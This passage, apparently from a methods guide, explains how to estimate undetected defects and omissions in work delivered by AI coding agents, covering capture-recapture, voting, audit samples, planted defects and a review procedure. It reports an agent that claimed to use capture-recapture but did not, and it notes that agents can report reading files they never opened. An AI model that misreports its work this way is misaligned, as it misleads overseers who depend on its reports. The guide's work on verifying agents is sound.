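Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 had no failures on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when only 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.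 Some programs also left out checks on whether a condition applied.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates how much voting helped with shared mistakes, because one very poor program caused more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Voting is a poor way to find omissions because it discards a step that only one agent included, even if that step is necessary. The organiser should instead examine every difference between the agents' work.

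Bai and colleagues' results show how often this could still fail. On 26 of their 150 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks produced code with the same type of weakness, and on four tasks six of the seven did. An organiser who picked three of the seven at random to compare on one of those four tasks would have had a 57% chance of picking three that all had the weakness. The frameworks all used the same model and similar prompts, so agents with different models might share fewer weaknesses.

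### A named method that the agent never used

An organiser may also ask an AI agent to calculate the estimate. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 that named capture-recapture as its method but never used it. The agent had to estimate how many distinct valuable documents a group of sources held. Its instructions required capture-recapture because the sources contained many copies of the same documents.

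The agent sampled about 30 documents from each source and estimated what share were valuable. It then multiplied each share by an assumed 100 or so documents per source and added a package of documents it had bought. This gave an estimate of 108 documents, with a range of 75 to 145, but the true total was 1,505. The three sources it could sample held 451, 463 and 1,498 documents, and the agent had no evidence for its assumption of 100. It had already downloaded the digital fingerprints that would have shown which documents recurred, but it hadn't used them.

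An AI critic that could see the record of the agent's work, but not the correct answer, noticed this. After the criticism, the agent drew 450 documents from one source and found 391 distinct ones, of which 336 appeared once and 51 appeared twice. Chao's formula gives 391 + 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,498, the size that Wang and colleagues give for the largest source.

The agent's final answer was 2,471, with a range of 2,129 to 2,813. This was closer to the true value than the first answer but still 64% too high. The estimator had worked well for that source, so at least some of the error must have come from other parts of the calculation.

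An organiser who receives such an estimate should ask for the detection table and recalculate the result. In this case, asking for f1 and f2 would have exposed the problem immediately, because the agent had not counted them in its first attempt.

### When the estimate is usable

An estimate of missing work is worth using if these conditions hold:

- **Somebody has checked the explicit list.** Omissions from the list should stay out of the detection table, because every reviewer can find them easily. If both reviewers in the invented case had also reported ten missing items from a list, the estimated number still undetected would have fallen from 1.2 to 0.4, although they had searched no harder for the rest.
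- **The requester has explained any unwritten rules.** Sion and April propose a "Verification Contract" that sets out what somebody must demonstrate for each requirement and records any open questions. A person approves it before the agent starts. Once an unwritten rule is in the contract, a reviewer can check it like any other item. Sion and April didn't test such contracts in their study. An audit sample is no substitute for asking, because a sample has to come from a list of items, and an unknown rule isn't on one.
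- **The reviewers knew to look for missing work.** They also needed the original request and enough information about the old system to judge what the new one should contain.
- **Every row describes something the task required.** The rows should also be at a similar level of detail.
- **The lists have enough entries in common.** The *Context Engineering* example, with lists of 0 and 12, shows what can happen otherwise. Chapman's formula gives a total of 12, as if the review had found everything. But whenever one reviewer finds nothing, the formula simply returns the length of the other reviewer's list.
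- **The report makes clear what the estimate covers.** In the invented case, the organiser could report that about one inferable omission probably remains, and that this figure excludes any rules known only to the requester.

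## Deciding whether to review again and checking the estimate

An organiser who has a usable estimate of the undetected defects has three options. They can accept the work, add another reviewer, mainly to find more defects, or check a sample of the items that nobody flagged, mainly to find out whether the estimate is right.

Ahrefors and colleagues built such choices into their inspection process as decision points, where a capture-recapture estimate guides the next step. In a parallel review, the best time for the first decision is after the moderator has completed the detection table and before the author repairs anything. Another reviewer can then read the same version, and their findings become a new column in the table. Repairs change the set of defects, so any review after them needs a new table.

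### Setting a limit in advance

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, give two possible reasons for inspecting a document again. Too many defects may remain in it, or the reviewers may have found too small a share of them. The two can lead to opposite decisions, as in this invented example:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
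|---|---|---|
| Pages | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 10 |
| Found | 80 | 5 |
| Estimated recall | 80% | 50% |
| Estimated still missing | 20 | 5 |

A company that requires 70% recall would accept the first document and review the second again, although the first has four times as many defects left. Recall is a good measure of how well the review worked, but someone deciding whether to accept a document needs a limit on the number of defects left.

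The simplest way to decide, listed in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, is to let the participants choose at the end of the inspection meeting. El Emam and colleagues instead had 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom inspect code with a checklist and then estimate what percentage of the defects they had found. An engineer who found 15 defects and thought this was 75% of them was in effect estimating a total of 20. The median error of these estimates was zero, as mentioned in the first section, and decisions based on them were consistently better than never inspecting again. The method needs only one reviewer, so it is a reasonable starting point for human reviewers. It is riskier with AI models because an agent can report reading files it never opened.

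If documents often need a second review, the cause probably lies in an earlier stage of the work. El Emam and colleagues pass on the advice to respond with preventive measures, such as an informal check before the formal inspection. With an AI agent, this could mean improving its instructions instead of adding more reviews of similar work.

### Using an interval and the cost of a missed defect

A single estimate is a poor basis for deciding whether to review again, especially with two reviewers. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation, the organiser accepted a document if its estimated recall was at least 57%. With Chapman's estimator, this rule led to the right decision less than half the time in 29 of the 48 conditions. Raising the limit to 70% reduced that to 18 conditions. The stricter limit helped because the estimated totals were usually too low, which made the estimated recall too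 high.

El-Emam and Laitenberger suggest calculating the probability that the number of defects is above or below a limit. A confidence interval gives part of this information, and Thelin and colleagues also prefer intervals to single estimates. In the example with five reviewers and 20 known defects, the first-order jackknife estimates that 6.4 defects remain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 17. An organiser can accept the document if the limit is 20 undetected defects, but should not if the limit is one.

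If the limit is eight, we can't tell from the interval whether more than eight defects remain. But we can treat the log-normal curve used to calculate it as a rough probability distribution, which gives about a one-in-three chance that they do. The real chance is probably higher, because the curve accounts only for random variation and the estimates are usually too low.

Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how much time the missed defects would waste. Suppose another reviewer would need 12 hours. If accepting a document with more than eight undetected defects would waste 100 hours, the expected loss is about 33 hours, so it makes sense to keep looking. If the author can easily repair the defects later and would waste only 20 hours, the expected loss is about 7 hours, and the organiser can accept the document.

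### What one more reviewer can add

Another reviewer won't find every remaining defect, so the organiser also needs to know how many that reviewer is likely to find. Chang and Zhang's limit on the average number of new defects is f1 / *k*. In the same example this is 8 / 5, so a sixth reviewer would add at most 1.6 defects on average.

To see why, call the sixth reviewer F. F's new defects are those that F finds and A, B, C, D and E all miss, so F is the only one among A, B, C, D and F to find them. Those five reviewers are interchangeable with the original five, each of whom was the only one to find 8 / 5 = 1.6 defects on average. F therefore can't find more than 1.6 new defects on average.

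This limit can show that another reviewer isn't worth the time. If finding a defect now saves five hours of later work, 1.6 defects save eight hours at most, so a similar reviewer who spends 12 hours will lose time on average. If each defect saves 33 hours, the reviewer could save up to about 53 hours. Another review is then promising, but it may still lose time because the reviewer may find fewer than 1.6 defects.

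The limit doesn't apply to a reviewer who uses a different method. After five people have found almost everything that reading the code can reveal, a sixth who runs the program may still find ten new defects in an hour.

### What agreement and acceptance can show

Chang and Zhang also ask what an organiser could learn from the reviewers' findings if unlimited data removed the effect of chance. In their setting, AI agents search a collection and pass some items to a human expert, who checks only those. In a code review, the items could be functions, and the agents would pass on the ones they think are defective.

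Agreement between agents doesn't show that they are right. Agents built on similar models may judge an item by the same features, so items that look alike to one agent look alike to all of them. Suppose 100 functions look the same to every agent, and 30 of them have a defect that depends on something the agents can't see. The agents make 30 errors if they call every function sound and 70 if they call every function defective. Adding agents that can't see the difference either can't bring the number of errors below 30.

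The agents would give the same answers if 70 of the functions were defective instead of 30, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which number is right, however many agents there are. A method that rates agents by how often they agree with one another can therefore reward them for sharing a mistake.

An expert who checks the agents' findings learns their precision but very little about recall. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers choose 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and experts accept 120 of the 200, so precision is 60%. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 papers could be acceptable, so recall could be anywhere from 13% (120/920) to 100%.

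The overlap can rule out the higher values of recall if a paper being found by one reviewer doesn't make the others less likely to find it. Under that assumption, comparing reviewers 1 and 2 on the papers that reviewer 3 missed gives the minimum of 150 missed papers mentioned earlier (30 × 30 / 6), so recall was at most 120 / 270, or 44%.

An organiser can divide the reviewers in several ways, calculate the minimum number of missed papers for each, and use the highest. Treating reviewers 1 and 2 as one team and comparing them with reviewer 3 gives a minimum of 66 × 30 / 24, or about 83, so the minimum of 150 is more informative.

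Overlap can't raise the lower end of the range above 13%, because the reviewers may have had no chance of recognising many of the papers they missed. The upper end is also unreliable if the reviewers specialised, in which case Chang and Zhang recommend calculating the minimum separately within each speciality.

### Checking a sample of what nobody flagged

An audit sample is a random sample of the items that no reviewer flagged. Checking these items thoroughly gives direct evidence about what the reviewers missed. Lawyers who use software to search large document collections call a similar check an elusion test.

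In the conference example, the experts could read 192 of the 800 papers that the AI reviewers didn't choose. If 36 of them (18.75%) were acceptable, the estimate for all 800 would be 150. Chang and Zhang calculate that a sample of this size gives a margin of ±0.05 with 95% confidence. The margin is a share of all 1,000 papers, or 50 papers either way, so the number missed would be between 100 and 200.

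| Evidence | Acceptable papers missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts on the 200 chosen papers | 0 to 800 | 13% to 100% |
| The same, with overlap and no negative dependence | 150 to 800 | 13% to 44% |
| The verdicts and an audit that finds 36 of 192 acceptable | 100 to 200 | 38% to 55% |

The audit requires no assumptions about the reviewers, such as whether they conferred, specialised or shared a blind spot, because the experts read a random sample of papers. It can also test the overlap estimate's assumption that the reviewers found papers independently. If the audit had shown that only about 40 acceptable papers were missing, that would have meant the reviewers were less likely to find the same papers than independent reviewers would be.

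Instead of doing the audit, the experts could read the papers a fourth AI reviewer chooses. That reviewer would add at most 90 / 3 = 30 acceptable papers on average. If the experts accepted 60% of its new choices, as before, finding those 30 would take 50 readings. The audit should find at least 36 if the reviewers tended to find the same papers, but it would take 192 readings. With the fourth reviewer, the experts would probably find more acceptable papers per reading, but only the audit reliably shows how many are missing.

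#### How many items to check

The number of reviewers doesn't affect the size of the sample. For a rough calculation, let *M* be the number of unflagged items and *e* the margin as a share of them. Calculate *n₀* = 0.96 / *e*², and then check

*n* = *n₀* / (1 + *n₀* / *M*)

items for 95% confidence. In the example, *e* is 50 / 800, or 0.0625, and the formula gives 188, close to the exact answer of 192. Chang and Zhang's general formula asks for 473 because it is more cautious than necessary. A much longer list needs only a slightly larger sample. With 8,000 unflagged items and the same percentage margin, 239 would be enough.

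This calculation suits a list with many defective items. If defects are rare, the organiser will usually want to know how many there could be when the sample contains none. For a list of 300 unflagged items, the answers are:

| Items checked, with no defects found | Largest number of defective items still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 27 |
| 60 | 13 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 150 | 4 |

A clean sample of 30 items is weak evidence that the other 270 have no defects. If even one or two defects would be unacceptable, the organiser may have to check almost the whole list.

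#### What to put on the list

For errors, the list can contain the parts of the delivered work, such as its functions or database tables. Smaller items are usually better because they are easier to check thoroughly. An item that a reviewer flagged may also contain a defect that nobody noticed, and a sample of unflagged items would miss it. The organiser can separately check some flagged items for defects not already known.

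To catch omissions, the list being sampled must come from the requirements. If the agent moved 38 of 40 database tables, a sample of the 38 delivered tables can't include either missing one, so the sample should be drawn from the original list of 40. With only 40 tables, it is better to check them all.

Sampling is more useful for the omissions that a reviewer has to infer. Suppose the request has 55 requirements, and the organiser asks the same six questions about each, such as what happens if the input is missing or the connection drops. If the reviewers flagged 30 of the resulting 330 items, 300 remain to sample from. The audit still can't reveal an omission that none of the questions covers, such as an approval rule that only the finance department knows.

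The audit also depends on who does the checking. Chang and Zhang define an acceptable paper as one that the expert would accept, so their expert can't be wrong. A real checker can overlook a defect, and an AI model that took part in the review would probably overlook the same defects again. For code, the best check is to run the program and try to make each item fail.

The results can show where to look next. *Supporting Software Inspections through Fault Content Estimation and Effectiveness Analysis* (Ahrefors, 2002) proposed using samples to decide where inspectors should concentrate, and a simulation suggested that this could make inspections more efficient. For example, if most of the defects in an audit sample concern payments, reviewing the payment code again is likely to find more defects than reviewing everything again for the same effort.

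### Planting defects to test the reviewers

Seeding is another way to check an estimate. Suppose the organiser plants ten errors and ten omissions in a copy of the work before the review:

| Kind | Planted | Planted defects found | Real defects found | Estimated real total | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Omissions | 10 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Both | 20 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 10 |

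The reviewers found 15 of the 20 planted defects, or 75%. If they also found 75% of the real ones, the 30 real defects they found imply a total of 30 / 0.75 = 40, leaving ten undetected. Counting omissions separately from other defects shows that most of those ten are omissions. Students in the discarded Technion experiment who hadn't been told to look for missing content had the same weakness, finding only a few of the planted omissions.

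If the planted defects were easier to find than the real ones, and the reviewers found only half of the real ones, the total would be 60 and 30 would remain. Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. Finding 15 of the 20 planted defects is consistent with a true recall of about 51% to 91%, which would leave between 3 and 29 real defects undetected.

Omissions are particularly hard to plant realistically. The organiser creates one by removing something the agent included, such as the retry after a dropped connection. But the agent thought of the retry, so a similar AI reviewer probably will too. Real omissions are more likely to be things neither would think of.

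A low score on planted defects is a strong warning, but a high score is only mildly reassuring. Planting many defects can distort the review, because some AI models find a smaller share of defects when a file contains more of them. The organiser should keep an unchanged copy of the work so nobody delivers the planted defects by mistake.

Seeding is also useful for comparing reviews over time. Kantorowitz and colleagues suggest that a company plant representative defects in its own documents to measure its inspectors' expertise, then repeat the measurement to see whether a new inspection method has helped.

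### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

Before releasing software, an organiser may care more about how often users will encounter the remaining defects than about how many there are. Ten defects in an obscure settings menu could affect fewer people than one on the sign-in page.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate this risk without estimating the total number of defects. They use a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If users encounter defects *n* times during a trial, and *s* defects appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new defect is about *s* / *n*.

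Suppose users encounter defects 200 times, and ten of the defects come up only once. Each of those ten would have been new if its encounter had happened last. The chance that the last encounter involved a new defect was therefore about 10 / 200, or 5%, and the chance for the next encounter should be similar.

The 5% is a chance per encounter with a defect. The paper also treats it as the chance per user, which is right only if every user meets exactly one defect. If the 200 encounters came from 1,000 users, most of whom met no defects, it is better to divide the number of defects that exactly one user met by the number of users. With ten such defects, the next user has at most about a 1% chance of meeting a new defect. This is Chang and Zhang's limit of f1 / *k*, with users in place of reviewers.

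Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. They tested it on simulated software with 20 defects, all equally likely to come up:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Actual chance of a new defect | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

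With 25 encounters, the estimate was too low in almost half of the samples, so an organiser who wants a dependable upper limit has to add a margin for chance variation.

The data must also record how often users encounter each defect. Ordinary defect reports are unsuitable because users often don't report a defect that someone else has already reported, which makes common defects look rare. Software that automatically records each crash avoids this problem, but it usually misses defects such as missing features, which don't usually cause crashes. The reviewers' detection table is no substitute because it doesn't record users' encounters with defects.

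The estimate applies only to the version that people used. If a defect prevents many users from signing in, they can't encounter defects beyond the sign-in page. The paper argues that the estimate covers these hidden defects, since only people who get past the first defect can reach them. But repairing the sign-in page lets everyone through, which can sharply raise the chance of encountering a new defect. The organiser should therefore start a new count after a major repair. The estimate also treats a misaligned button and a lost payment as equally serious, so serious defects are worth counting separately.

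### A procedure for one delivery from an AI agent

For a delivery such as the database move, the organiser can proceed in this order:

1. Before the agent starts, write down the requirements and ask the requester about any unwritten rules. Decide how many undetected defects would be acceptable, what a missed defect would cost and which estimator to use.
2. Keep an unchanged copy of the delivered work and check every item on the explicit list. If many items are missing, send the work back before paying for a review.
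3. Give the same version to at least four reviewers, and tell them to look for omissions as well as errors. Leave out the model that did the work. If the reviewers are AI models, keep a log of the files they open. Use a copy with planted defects if there is doubt about whether the reviewers can find omissions.
4. Collect the reports before anyone discusses them. Remove planted defects and false reports, match the rest and complete the detection table.
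5. Calculate Chao's minimum, the main estimate and its interval.
6. If even the minimum is above the limit, ask the agent to redo the weakest parts with better instructions. Then start a new review with a new table.
7. If the limit lies between the minimum and the upper end of the interval, multiply f1 / *k* by the cost of a missed defect. If the result is more than the cost of another reviewer, add one and return to step 4. If it is less, consider a reviewer who works differently, such as one who runs the program.
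8. Before accepting the work, draw an audit sample from a list based on the requirements. Someone who took no part in the review should check it. If the sample shows that too many defects may remain, review the affected parts again, whatever the capture-recapture estimate was.
9. Have the agent repair the known defects, and check each repair. If possible, release the work to a small group of users first, and record how many of them meet each new defect.
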